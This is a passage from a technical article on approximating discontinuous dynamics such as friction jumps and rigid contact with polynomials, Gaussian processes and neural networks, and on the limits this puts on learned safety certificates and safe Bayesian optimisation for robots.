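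An error of 0.01 therefore requires a degree of about 28, and an error of 0.001 requires about 280. The formula β/n is already roughly right at degree two, where it gives 0.14 and the best polynomial, x² + 1/8, has an error of 0.125. Adding a cubic term does not reduce the error because |x| is an even function. The degree-three kernel in the pendulum experiment does worse because it has no constant term and cannot generate x² + 1/8. Its best fit is about 1.207x², which is off by up to 0.207.

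Bernstein also studied |x|^α for other positive powers α. *Asymptotics of the best polynomial approximation of |x|^p* (Nazarov, Peherstorfer and colleagues, 2018) recounts that, if α is not an even integer, the error is close to μ(α)/n^α for large degree n, where μ(α) is a positive constant with no known explicit formula. For α = 0.1, reducing the error tenfold takes a degree ten billion times as high.

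As α shrinks towards zero, |x|^α approaches a function that is 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else, which has a jump of size J = 1. The factor n^α tends to 1, so a higher degree no longer helps, and Bernstein showed that μ(α) tends to 1/2. Polynomial approximation therefore gets gradually worse as α shrinks, and its error approaches J/2.

### Leaving a gap around the step

Suppose that the model may be wrong in a narrow gap −a < x < a around the step but has to be accurate on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. This is an easier problem, since a polynomial can use the gap to climb from −1 to 1. Eremenko and Yuditskii (2008), in *Uniform approximation of sgn x by polynomials and entire functions*, found how fast the error falls. If L is the smallest worst-case error outside the gap for polynomials of degree 2m + 1, then for large m

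L ≈ (1 − a)/√(πa) · 1/√m · ((1 − a)/(1 + a))^m.

For a = 0.1, the first factor is 1.606 and the last is 0.818^m. This gives L = 0.0102 at m = 18 and 0.0081 at m = 19, so an error of 0.01 requires degree 39. For a = 0.01, the first factor is 5.585 and the last is 0.980^m, so the same error requires m = 186, or degree 373. These are estimates, because the formula is exact only in the limit of large m.

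When a is small, (1 − a)/(1 + a) is close to e^(−2a), so a gap one tenth as wide requires about ten times the degree. Malykhin and Ryutin (2023), in *Polynomial approximation on disjoint segments and amplification of approximation*, prove an upper bound on the error of 2 exp(−nr/30) at every degree n, where r is the width of the gap divided by the length of the whole interval. The constant is conservative, and for a = 0.1 the bound guarantees an error of 0.01 only from degree 1,590. They also quote a lower bound by Ivanov and Totik with the same dependence on n and r, so the degree must grow as the gap narrows, whichever polynomial is used.

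The error still falls exponentially when the step is not in the middle of the interval. In *Polynomials of the best uniform approximation to sgn(x) on two intervals*, Eremenko and Yuditskii (2018) treat this case, in which the intervals on either side of the step have unequal lengths and the rate depends on both.

The approximation has not improved inside the gap. The best polynomial is odd, so it is zero at x = 0, and its error just beside that point is still close to 1.

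### Replacing the step by a steep curve

We can also replace the step with a steep but smooth curve such as tanh(100x), which rises from −0.96 to 0.96 between x = −0.02 and x = 0.02. Weierstrass's theorem applies to this function, and the error of the best polynomial falls exponentially as the degree increases. The rate depends on how far the function extends into the complex plane before it becomes infinite.

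To find the rate, draw an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1 and let h be its height above the real line. *Multivariate polynomial approximation in the hypercube* (2016) traces the rule to a memoir that Bernstein wrote in 1912: if the function is analytic inside the ellipse, polynomials of degree n achieve an error that falls essentially like ρ^(−n), where

ρ = h + √(1 + h²).

tanh(z) becomes infinite at z = iπ/2, so tanh(100x) does so at x = iπ/200, only 0.0157 above the real line. This limits both h and ln ρ to 0.0157. Solving ρ^(−n) = 0.001 gives n = 6.91/0.0157, or about 440. This assumes the constant in front of ρ^(−n) is 1, and each factor of two in that constant changes n by 44.

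Guaranteeing the error takes a higher degree. *Fast computation and theoretical guarantees for the NPMLE in exponential family mixtures* (2026) gives the error bound with its constant, 2C/((ρ − 1)ρ^n), where C bounds the size of the function on the ellipse. C is infinite for an ellipse through iπ/200, so the bound needs a slightly smaller one. *Quantum Channel Polynomial Processing* (2026) explains that a larger ellipse gives faster decay but may also give a larger C. For tanh(100x), the best compromise is an ellipse about 94 per cent as high as the one through iπ/200, and the bound then guarantees an error of 0.001 once the degree reaches about 960.

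The degree grows in proportion to the steepness. For tanh(10x), the same estimate gives a degree of about 44, but that curve rises over an interval ten times as wide. Even a perfect fit to tanh(100x) would differ from the true step by almost 1 just beside x = 0, because tanh(100x) is only a substitute for the step.

### What a high degree costs

A polynomial of degree n in k variables has (n + k)!/(n! k!) coefficients. With four variables, such as two joint angles and their velocities, a polynomial of degree three has 35 coefficients. Polynomials of the degrees worked out above have many more.

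| Function on [−1, 1] | Worst-case error | Approximate degree | Coefficients in four variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 0.01 | 28 | 35,960 |
| sign(x) outside \|x\| < 0.1 | 0.01 | 39 | 123,410 |
| sign(x) outside \|x\| < 0.01 | 0.01 | 373 | 828 million |
| tanh(100x) | 0.001 | 440 | 1.6 billion |

Collecting enough data may be feasible in the second case, if the engineer can safely drive the system through the whole region. With fewer than 123,410 measurements, some polynomial of degree 39 is zero at every data point but not everywhere, so the data leave part of the model undetermined. A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second can take that many in about two minutes.

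The search for a proof is the larger obstacle. For a model of degree p, the variance in the sum-of-squares condition has degree 2p, so the Gram matrix needs a row for every monomial up to degree p. With four states, it has 35 rows for p = 3 and 123,410 for p = 39, before counting the variables that stand for the model error.

A symmetric matrix with 123,410 rows has 7.6 billion distinct entries, which take up 61 gigabytes in double precision. Matching coefficients up to degree 78 adds 1.75 million linear equations. The solver also has to keep the matrix positive semidefinite. The standard test for this takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows, so each test takes about 44 billion times as long as it does at degree three.

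Rounding is another problem. At x = 0.5 the monomial x⁷⁸ is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Double precision carries about 16 significant digits, so a solver that works with plain monomials would lose this term when adding it to terms of ordinary size.

Knowing the structure of the friction can greatly reduce the number of coefficients. If friction depends on one velocity only, a polynomial of degree 39 in that velocity has just 40 coefficients. Only 20 of them matter if the friction is an odd function, and Devonport and colleagues point out that the kernel can then omit the even powers. The error of J/2 inside the gap remains even with these smaller polynomials. The engineer also has to know in which variable the jump occurs. Friction in a real joint may depend on its load and position too, and each further variable increases the number of coefficients again.

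### Overshoot in least-squares fits

The figures so far are for the polynomial of each degree with the smallest worst-case error. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process instead minimises the sum of the squared errors at the data points plus a penalty, σₙ² times the squared norm of the polynomial. With many evenly spread measurements, the penalty has little effect and the posterior mean is close to an ordinary least-squares fit.

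For sign(x) on the interval from −1 to 1, the least-squares line is 1.5x and the least-squares cubic is (45x − 35x³)/16. The cubic rises to 1.23 at x = 0.65 and falls back to 0.63 at x = 1. It lowers the root-mean-square error from the line's 0.5 to 0.375, but the worst error, next to the jump, is still 1.

For a brick on a level table with a friction coefficient of 0.5, friction causes a deceleration of 4.9 m/s² at every velocity. The cubic model predicts 6.0 m/s² at 0.65 m/s and 3.1 m/s² at 1 m/s. A proof could therefore rely on more braking than friction provides around 0.65 m/s, unless the error bound ησ(x) there is at least 1.1 m/s².

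As the degree rises, the peak narrows and moves towards the jump, but its height does not fall to 1. This is the Gibbs phenomenon, best known from Fourier series, which build a function from sine and cosine waves. *Gibbs Phenomenon and Friedel Oscilations* (2026) tracks the peak for a square pulse from 5 terms to 550 and gives the limiting overshoot as about 8.95 per cent of the jump. For sign(x), which jumps by 2, the limiting peak height is therefore about 1.179.

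The same limit appears for many families of polynomials. Antu and Cullinan (2022), in *Towards a Universal Gibbs Constant*, prove it for the Laguerre and Hermite polynomials, which give least-squares fits on unbounded ranges with weights that shrink at large x. They ask whether the constant is universal. Cullinan and Young (2026), in *The Gibbs phenomenon for the Krawtchouk polynomials*, found an apparent exception. Krawtchouk polynomials give least-squares fits at equally spaced points, with the largest weights in the middle. The computed peak falls to 1.066 with 601 points, but they have not proved its limit.

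Their fit passes through every data point and overshoots only between them, so an engineer who checked the model against its training data would find no error.

Other smooth models have the same problem. *WLS-ENO Remap* (2019) lists splines, wavelets and radial basis functions among the methods that produce such oscillations. It describes a precise bound on the size of the oscillations as impractical for least-squares fits in two or more dimensions. An engineer therefore cannot take 9 per cent of the jump as a safety margin for a system with four states.

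### Approximating the completed graph

Polynomials do converge to a step if one measures distance differently. Draw the graph of sign(x) and add the vertical segment from −1 to 1 at x = 0. The result is the completed graph. A polynomial p is within h of it if, at every x between −1 and 1,

sign(x − h) − h ≤ p(x) ≤ sign(x + h) + h.

Away from the jump, this requires p(x) to be within h of the true value. Within h of the jump, p(x) may take any value between −1 − h and 1 + h, so a polynomial can climb there and still meet the requirement.

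Eremenko and Yuditskii prove that the smallest achievable h at degree 2m + 1 is close to log(m)/(2m) for large m, so it tends to zero. The polynomial of degree 373 from the earlier example is nearly the best for h = 0.01, because its error outside the gap and the half-width of the gap are both about 0.01. For this degree, m = 186 and the formula gives 0.014 instead of 0.01, because it becomes accurate only slowly as m grows. Eremenko and Yuditskii also cite Sendov's result that polynomials of degree n can approximate any bounded function on an interval in this sense, with an error of order log(n)/n.

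For the brick, the vertical segment of the completed graph corresponds to the set of accelerations that Filippov's definition of a solution allows at zero velocity. Convergence to this graph may not be enough for a proof.

The method of Devonport and colleagues needs more than closeness to the completed graph, because its confidence bound |w(x) − m(x)| ≤ ησ(x) compares the model and the truth at the same state. At x = 0.0001, sign(x) is 1, but a polynomial that climbs gradually through the gap is still close to 0. The error there is almost 1, even though the polynomial is within 0.01 of the completed graph. To cover this error, ησ(x) would have to be small outside the gap and rise to about 1 inside it. But σ(x)² is also a polynomial, so it too needs a high degree to rise and fall within a gap 0.02 wide.

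Whether the error in the gap matters depends on how long the system stays there. Suppose the friction model is the degree-373 polynomial fitted for velocities between −1 and 1 m/s. If the friction coefficient on the 20-degree slope is only 0.2, a brick pushed uphill slides back down. Its velocity crosses the gap in under 10 milliseconds, and in that time the error in friction changes the velocity by less than 0.02 m/s.

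With a coefficient of 0.5, the real brick stops and stays at zero velocity, in the middle of the gap. The model has no friction at zero velocity, so its brick has to keep moving for friction to balance gravity, and it creeps downhill at a steady speed of less than a centimetre per second.

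## What happens to the error bound when the dynamics do not fit the kernel

A model that is wrong near a jump can still support a valid proof if its error bound is wide enough there. In the bound |w(x) − m(x)| ≤ ησ(x), the factor η comes from a theorem that assumes w lies in the kernel's RKHS and has a norm below a known number. The standard deviation σ(x) does not depend on the labels. The bound therefore does not widen when the measurements contradict the kernel.

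### A narrow band around a wrong prediction

Suppose the true w is 0 below x = 1 and −1 above it, and an engineer measures it at 100 points spread evenly between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. With the kernel k(x, y) = xy and a noise variance of 0.01, the variance formula gives σ(x) = 0.035|x|. If the measurements happen to be exact, every label is zero, so m(x) = 0 everywhere. At x = 1.2, the band with η = 3 is ±0.125, but the error is 1, or 24 standard deviations.

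More data from the same range make this worse. With 10,000 points, the band at x = 1.2 narrows to ±0.0125, but the error is still 1.

With Devonport and colleagues' kernel, the variance can fall far below its prior value k(x, x) even far from any data, although they write that it stays close to that value. In this example, the prior variance at x = 1.2 is 1.44, and the 100 measurements reduce it to 0.0017, although the nearest one is 0.7 away.

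A measurement beyond the jump does not widen the band either. Suppose the engineer adds one point at x = 1.2, with the correct label −1. The mean there moves to −0.15, which is still wrong by 0.85, but the band shrinks from ±0.125 to ±0.115. Comparing the label with the prediction would reveal the misfit, but the method does not include this comparison.

The false band can lead to a false certificate. Let the closed loop be ẋ = −0.5x + w(x), with V = x². For any error within the band, V falls at every x ≠ 0, so the proof certifies any bounded region around the origin. If w = −1 above x = 1, this is harmless because the step pushes the state back towards the origin. If w were +1 there, the data, band and certificate would be the same, but a state starting at x = 1.2 would move away from the origin and settle at x = 2. Exploration would soon take the system past x = 1, because the exploration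 policy steers towards high variance and σ grows with |x|.

A kernel of higher degree gives a wider error band. With the kernel xy + (xy)² + (xy)³, the same 100 measurements give a band of ±2.2 at x = 1.2, which covers the jump. After 10,000 measurements, which a sensor taking 1,000 readings a second collects in ten seconds, the band narrows to ±0.25 and the certificate is unsafe again.

Choosing η by a theorem instead of setting it to 3 does not solve the problem. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a formula that they derive from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

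η = ‖h‖ + (R/σₙ) √(ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here h is the function to be learned, and the noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. For the kernel xy, the 100 points, R = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a norm of at most 1, the formula gives η = 4.6. The band at x = 1.2 is then ±0.19, which is still far too narrow. The formula is correct for every straight line through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1, but w is not one of them.

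### Kernels whose uncertainty returns away from the data

The squared-exponential kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2ℓ²)), noticeably correlates the values at two points only if the points are within a few length scales ℓ of each other. With ℓ = 0.2 and the same 100 measurements, σ(1.2) is above 0.999, close to its prior value of 1. The band is ±3 and includes the true value of −1. A certificate based on this kernel would not extend to x = 1.2 without further data.

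This caution protects against a jump only when the jump is far from the data. Suppose the system has explored as far as x = 0.99 and measured w = 0 there. From that single measurement, the prediction at x = 1.01 is 0 ± 0.42, but the true value is −1, which is outside that band. A system that explores in small steps will eventually reach a point this close to the jump.

The squared-exponential kernel cannot represent the jump either. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), uses a distance between points that the kernel itself defines:

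d(x, y)² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y).

Every function h in the RKHS satisfies |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ ‖h‖ d(x, y), where d(x, y) is the norm of k(·, x) − k(·, y). This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because h(x) − h(y) is the inner product of h with k(·, x) − k(·, y). If the kernel is continuous, d(x, y) tends to zero as y approaches x, so every h in the RKHS is continuous. This applies to polynomial, squared-exponential and Matérn kernels.

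The inequality also implies that a steep ramp has a large norm. With ℓ = 0.2, a function that changes by 1 over a distance of 0.02 has a norm of at least 10, and one that changes by 1 over 0.002 has a norm of at least 100. As the ramp approaches a true step, the norm grows without limit, and so does the η that the theorem requires.

Many kernels, including the squared-exponential one, can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region arbitrarily closely. Fiedler and colleagues warn that this is not enough for the error bound, which requires the function itself to be in the RKHS. They add that even a kernel of the right family can fail if its length scale is wrong. They argue that research on misspecified kernels does not solve this, because some results have the wrong form for a safety guarantee and some algorithms may try unsafe inputs.

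### Gaps in the 2020 proof

Devonport and colleagues allow w to lie outside the RKHS, provided that some polynomial q stays within ε of w. To prove that the error bound still applies, they treat each measurement of w as a measurement of q with an extra error of at most ε, so the total noise is below σₙ + ε. They then apply the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues to q, which is in the RKHS and has a finite norm if the degree of the kernel is high enough.

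That theorem does not cover this step. As Devonport and colleagues quote it, it requires only bounded noise, but the proof by Srinivas and colleagues also needs the zero-mean condition. Zero-mean noise averages out over many measurements, so the band can shrink as data accumulate. The difference between w and q does not average out, because it is the same every time the system visits a given state.

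For the cart on the level track, friction is 0.098 m/s² against the motion, so q = 0 stays within ε = 0.1 of w at every velocity. Suppose an engineer takes 100 exact measurements between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s and uses the kernel xy with σₙ = 0.1. Every label contributes a negative term to the slope of the fitted line, and the model is m(v) = −0.294v. At 1 m/s it predicts three times the true friction. The error of 0.196 m/s² exceeds the η = 3 band of ±0.104 m/s². With 10,000 measurements, the band shrinks to ±0.010 m/s² but the error stays the same.

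Widening the band fixes this. After N measurements, an approximation error of up to ε can shift the mean at x by at most σ(x) · ε√N/σₙ, so adding ε√N/σₙ to η is enough. For the cart, this adds 9.8 to η and widens the band at 1 m/s to ±0.44. Since σ(x) falls no faster than 1/√N, the added part of the band never shrinks to zero, however much data the system collects.

The same objection applies to finite differences even when w is a polynomial. Over a sampling interval h, they differ from the true rate by about h/2 times the second derivative of the state. For a given state and input, this error always has the same sign, so it does not average out either.

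The theorem covers q but not w, so the band also has to be wider by another ε, even at the origin. For ẋ = −0.5x + d with |d| ≤ 0.1, for example, the proof then shows only that the state ends up within |x| ≤ 0.2. If w is analytic and q is its Taylor polynomial, the gap between them approaches zero faster near the origin than the decrease in V does, and the problem disappears.

Another gap is that neither the stability theorem nor the optimisation problem requires the certified region to lie inside the region where q has to be close to w. The optimisation makes the certified region as large as possible, so it may well extend beyond where the assumption holds. In the example with the step at x = 1, the assumption holds with ε = 0 for |x| < 1, and the search would certify states far beyond that. If the engineer knew where the jump is, they could add a polynomial inequality to keep the certified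 region inside, and the same solver could handle it.

Devonport and colleagues state that their guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ "over the GP distribution", as if w had been drawn at random. But the theorem they use applies to a fixed function, and its probability is over the measurement noise. The theorem also applies to each component of w separately, so with n unknown components, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − nδ. This makes no difference for the pendulum, which has only one unknown component.

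For smooth dynamics such as the pendulum's gravity term, these gaps are mostly small, and a slightly wider band would cover them. But at a jump of size J, ε is at least J/2, and the corrections are as large as the effect the model was supposed to learn.

### Safety violations caused by a wrong norm bound

Even when the unknown function is in the RKHS, the bound requires a number at least as large as the function's norm. Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when this number is wrong in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a parameter, such as a controller gain, by trial and error. SafeOpt looks for the value with the best performance and may try only values whose performance is above a safety threshold. It learns a performance function instead of a vector field, but it relies on the same kind of band.

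They first checked the band itself, using 100 random functions with norm 10 from the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and set η = 2, a common choice in practice. On average, the function left the band at one or more points for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depends heavily on the function.

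Then they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. They again set η to 2 in one version, and in the others they computed it from the formula above, with δ = 0.01 and different assumptions about the norm.

| Setting (true norm 10) | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
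| Norm assumed to be 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the best value found as a share of the best possible value, both measured above the safety threshold. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is just under the permitted 1 per cent. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and for the worst one 1,338 of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe value. Assuming twice the true norm as a precaution is safe, but two thirds of the runs then made no progress.

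All the functions in this test are synthetic, depend on one variable and have a finite norm, so only the direction of the effect carries over to a robot, not the percentages. A function with a jump has no finite norm, so any value an engineer enters for the norm is too small.

An upper bound on the RKHS norm is hard to find even for smooth functions. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways, for instance as an integral that penalises high frequencies, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which an engineer could use one of these to derive a bound from knowledge of the system. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the proven η with a rule of thumb, typically a constant between 2 and 4. Under the formula above, the η = 3 used in the pendulum experiment could be valid only for functions whose norm is below 3.

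### A Lipschitz constant in place of the norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the safety decision away from the Gaussian process. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L of the performance function and a bound E on the noise. After a measurement y at x, it regards another value x′ as safe if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h,

where h is now the safety threshold. The true performance at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L|x − x′| on the way to x′, so every value that passes the test really is safe. This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process only decides which of the safe values to try next, and η becomes a setting that the engineer can adjust freely.

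In the same test, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018 per cent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90 per cent. The researchers gave it a good value of L, which they computed from the true function on a fine grid and increased by 10 per cent. An engineer cannot do this for an unknown system, and estimating L from experiments would require measurements that are already safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

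This method also fails when the performance jumps. Let the performance be the step function from the first example, 0 below x = 1 and −1 above, with a threshold of −0.5 and E = 0.1. If L = 1 and the measurement at x = 0.9 is 0, the method classifies everything from there up to x = 1.3 as safe, including points where the performance is −1. A larger L doesn't prevent the error, but the measurement has to be closer to the jump for it to occur. With L = 10, a measurement of 0 at x = 0.98 leads the method to classify points up to x = 1.02 as safe.

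Such performance functions occur in practice. When a robot tries to throw a ball over a wall, a tiny difference in speed can determine whether the throw succeeds, and the landing point jumps from one side of the wall to the other.

Fiedler and colleagues note that their argument also works for functions that are less regular than Lipschitz functions, as long as the possible fall in performance tends to zero with the distance. The safety argument does not need the fall to tend to zero. If an engineer knows that the function never drops by more than J at a jump, and that at most one jump lies between x and x′, the test y − E − J − L|x − x′| ≥ h is also safe, but it always requires an extra margin of J. In the example, J = 1 and the threshold is only 0.5 below 0, so a measurement of 0 can never extend the safe set.

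### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm and try to estimate it. Tokmak and colleagues generate many random functions from the RKHS that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise, and compute the norm of each. They take one of the largest norms as the bound. They also train a neural network to predict the norm as an additional safeguard, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

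The result is a PAC guarantee. With confidence 1 − κ, the bound is at least as large as the true norm with probability 1 − γ, provided that the number m of random functions satisfies

(1 − γ)^(m−1) (1 + γ(m − 1)) ≤ κ.

For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, 64 functions are enough. The algorithm was tested on simulated robots and on a real inverted pendulum.

The guarantee assumes that the norm of the unknown function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The researchers choose how to generate the random functions, but the unknown function comes from the system being studied, so its norm may not follow that distribution. If the unknown function has a jump, the assumption is false, because every random function has a finite norm and the unknown function does not, but the algorithm would still return a number.

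Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, replace this assumption with one about smoothness. They calculate the smallest norm that a function in the RKHS can have if it passes through a given set of data points. This norm is never larger than that of the true function, so a finite data set alone gives only a lower bound. As the points get denser, the calculated norm rises towards the true one. If the function is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires, the remaining gap shrinks like a power of the spacing between the points. Wenzel and colleagues fit such a power law to the calculated norms and use its limit as an estimate of the true norm. A second algorithm estimates an upper bound in a similar way.

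Their method needs noise-free measurements that are safe to take, and their theory does not cover the squared-exponential kernel. But unlike the other methods, theirs provides a way to notice that the function does not fit. If the function is outside the RKHS, the calculated norms grow without limit as the points get denser, and the researchers argue that this growth is easy to detect.

A small calculation shows how the test would respond to a jump. Suppose the kernel is exp(−|x − y|) and two data points on either side of the step have values 0 and −1. The smallest possible norm of a function that fits both points is 2.35 when they are 0.1 apart, 7.1 at 0.01, and 22.4 at 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in spacing multiplies the norm by slightly more than 3, with no sign of levelling off. A steep ramp would produce the same figures until the spacing became smaller than the ramp's width.

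This test requires the system to cross the jump. In the first example, all 100 points lie below x = 1, where w is zero, so every calculated norm is zero and so is the estimate. Noise also spoils the test, because a function that passes exactly through noisy data becomes rougher as the points get closer together, whether or not the true function has a jump.

### Jumps and Sobolev smoothness

Wenzel and colleagues measure smoothness on the Sobolev scale, which roughly counts how many derivatives a function has and allows fractions. Their kernels, which include the widely used Matérn family, generate Sobolev spaces of smoothness τ, where τ must exceed d/2 for functions of d variables. This condition makes every function in the space continuous. A function with a jump across a smooth surface has smoothness below 1/2 in any number of dimensions.

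With one variable, the jump is therefore only just outside the largest of these spaces. With four state variables the threshold is 2, and with six it is 3. A rougher Matérn kernel allows the model to get closer to a jump, but its space still excludes jumps. The norm estimate also requires the function to be smoother than membership in the space requires.

Such kernels can still reduce the average error. A model that blurs the step over a width r is wrong by about J/2 within that width and accurate elsewhere, so its root-mean-square error is proportional to √r and falls as denser data make r smaller. The model's average error on a test set drawn from the whole region would therefore keep falling. But the safety proof depends on the largest error, which remains at least J/2 next to the jump.

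## Models that can represent discontinuous dynamics

The lower bound of J/2 on the error assumes only that the model is continuous, so it applies to neural networks built from continuous functions as well as to polynomials. But networks can be much steeper than polynomials of practical degree, so they might learn a jump well enough for most purposes. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) tests how well standard networks do this.

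### The effect of stiffness on neural networks

They simulated a 10-centimetre cube that falls on flat ground, tumbles and comes to rest. Their simulator, MuJoCo, lets objects sink slightly into each other. During contact, the depth r of the penetration approximately follows

r̈ = −bṙ − kr,

where k is the stiffness and b the damping. The researchers compared k = 100, 300 and 2,500 and adjusted b to keep the damping ratio the same. The time scale of the contact, 1/√k, falls from 100 milliseconds at the lowest stiffness to 20 at the highest, and the cube's deepest penetration falls from 40 millimetres to 12.

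For each stiffness, they generated 10,000 tosses with small measurement errors and tuned a separate network. The network predicts the cube's velocity 6.74 milliseconds ahead from its last 16 states. Even a perfect model makes errors when it starts from a noisy state, so the baseline was MuJoCo itself, started from the same noisy data.

The baseline's mean squared error rose from 0.0032 for the soft cube to 0.0836 for the hard one, but this accounted for only about half of the hard network's training error. With plenty of data, the rest of the training error was nearly ten times as large for the hard cube as for the soft one. Increasing the number of tosses from 50 to 5,000 reduced the gap between training and test error by a factor of more than 100 for the two softer cubes, but by less than 10 for the hard one. In predictions over 50 steps (a third of a second), the network trained on 5,000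 tosses of the hard cube did worse than the one trained on 50 tosses of the soft cube.

Parmar and colleagues attribute this to a preference for smooth functions. Many networks fit the same data, and common training methods tend to select the smoothest, which is wrong near an impact. Real contact is probably harder still, because a real cube does not visibly sink into a table, let alone by 12 millimetres, which is more than a tenth of its width. The study covers only one object without motors and two kinds of network, so it does not show that all networks have this problem.

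### Graph networks

Allen, Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, argue that the problem lies in the choice of network. Their graph network represents the cube by the corners of its surface mesh. It passes information between neighbouring corners in several rounds, then predicts each corner's acceleration. The researchers report that such networks, with no built-in assumptions about contact, predict real cube tosses more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators, even after training on only 8 to 16 tosses.

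On the simulated cubes of the 2021 study, the graph network's accuracy depended little on the stiffness. The mesh seems to be essential, since a version without it, which predicted the motion of the cube as a whole, had large errors and let the cube sink far into the floor. The mesh probably helps because contact depends on the height of each corner, and this relationship is much simpler than the one between the cube's full state and its next velocity.

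The network still replaces the jump with a steep slope. Smooth activation functions worked at least as well as ones with a kink. In another test, the cube started near 45 degrees, the angle at which it balances on an edge. It should fall left below that angle and right above it. A network trained on 256 real tosses predicted the correct side except at 44.75 degrees.

*Benchmarking Rigid Body Contact Models* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares three approaches on about 12,000 simulated tosses of 17 objects: a simulator with fitted contact parameters, a graph network, and a hybrid that learns friction and calculates the other contact forces. None was best in every test. As the objects became bouncier, the position error rose steadily for the two methods with a physics component and stayed fairly constant for the graph network, but the rotation error rose quickly for all three. The errors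 of the fitted simulator and the graph network also grew with the number of cubes in the scene.

Later work combines graph networks, which can learn contact, with physics equations. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) models robots made of rods and cables, using equations for the cable forces and motors and a graph network only for contact with the ground.

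In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated training data with a physics simulator, MuJoCo. They recorded three real runs of about 20 frames each, in which one cube is pushed into another on a table, and searched for the contact parameters that best reproduced them. Using these parameters reduced MuJoCo's average error on 14 other real runs from 1.14 to 0.73, in a measure that combines position and angle. They then trained a graph network on 3,000 runs from the adjusted simulator.

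Huang and colleagues report that the network is more accurate on real data than Brax, a simulator that also provides gradients, and about as accurate as MuJoCo. Since MuJoCo generated the training data, matching it is about the most one would expect. The general claim that networks cannot learn rigid contact therefore no longer holds, but these comparisons all measure average error, not maximum error.

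### Learning the distance to the floor

*ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) learns the distance between two bodies, which usually changes smoothly as they move. A known contact law then produces the jump, so the model does not have to fit it.

Take the falling ball, but let the height θ of the floor be unknown and let the ball stop dead when it lands, because ContactNets assumes impacts without rebound. The distance z − θ is a straight line in z. Let λ ≥ 0 be the change in velocity that the floor causes during a time step of length h, and let a prime mark the values at the end of the step. Then

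v′ = v − 9.81h + λ and z′ = z + hv′.

The contact law says that the ball does not end up below the floor, that the floor pushes but never pulls, and that it pushes only if it touches the ball:

z′ − θ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, λ(z′ − θ) = 0.

Solving these conditions for λ gives

λ = max(0, (θ − z)/h − v + 9.81h).

The only unknown is θ, and one impact determines it. If the ball arrives at −3 m/s and the next reading shows it at rest at z′ = 0, then λ is about 3. Since λ is positive, the last condition requires θ = z′ = 0. The same two readings would distort a polynomial fit. A step in free flight shows only that the floor is no higher than the ball.

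Real measurements are noisy and never satisfy the conditions exactly. For each guess θ, the method therefore looks for the λ that violates them least. If λ₀ = v′ − v + 9.81h is the observed effect of the floor, the loss for the ball is

min over λ ≥ 0 of (z′ − θ)²λ² + (λ₀ − λ)² = λ₀²(z′ − θ)²/(1 + (z′ − θ)²).

For λ₀ = 3, the loss is 0.09 for a guess 10 centimetres off and 0.35 for one 20 centimetres off, so it guides the search towards the right height. The squared error of the predicted velocity would not guide it, because if the guess is more than about 3 centimetres too low, the model's ball does not reach the floor within the time step, and the squared error is about 9 whether the guess is 10 or 20 centimetres off.

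For the cube, the loss has a distance for each possible contact and terms for friction and penetration. Finding the contact forces for a measured step is a convex problem because the motion is known. Predicting a step is harder because the forces and the motion depend on each other.

Pfrommer and colleagues tossed a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden surface and kept 570 of 750 recorded tosses. They compared their method, ContactNets, with a network that predicts the contact force directly. Both started from the known motion without contact. Trained on 32 tosses, ContactNets was at least comparable in position and better in rotation than the direct network trained on 256. In the direct network's predictions, the cube sank into the floor by more than 20 per cent of its width on average, compared with just under 2 per cent for the version of ContactNets that learns only the positions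 of the corners and the orientation of the floor.

This version assumes a polyhedron on a plane, and its training started from the true geometry with random errors of about 40 per cent. A neural network that had to learn the distance without such a starting shape was difficult to train, because it could start by representing a ceiling above the cube instead of a floor below it. The method also assumes rigid objects and an exact model of contact-free motion.

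If the learned distance is a polynomial, the contact law's conditions on λ are polynomial equations and inequalities. A sum-of-squares search can then include them with multipliers, as it includes the limit on the model error. This makes the contact law more practical for proofs than a graph network, which has no such polynomial conditions.

### A generalization bound for nearly discontinuous functions

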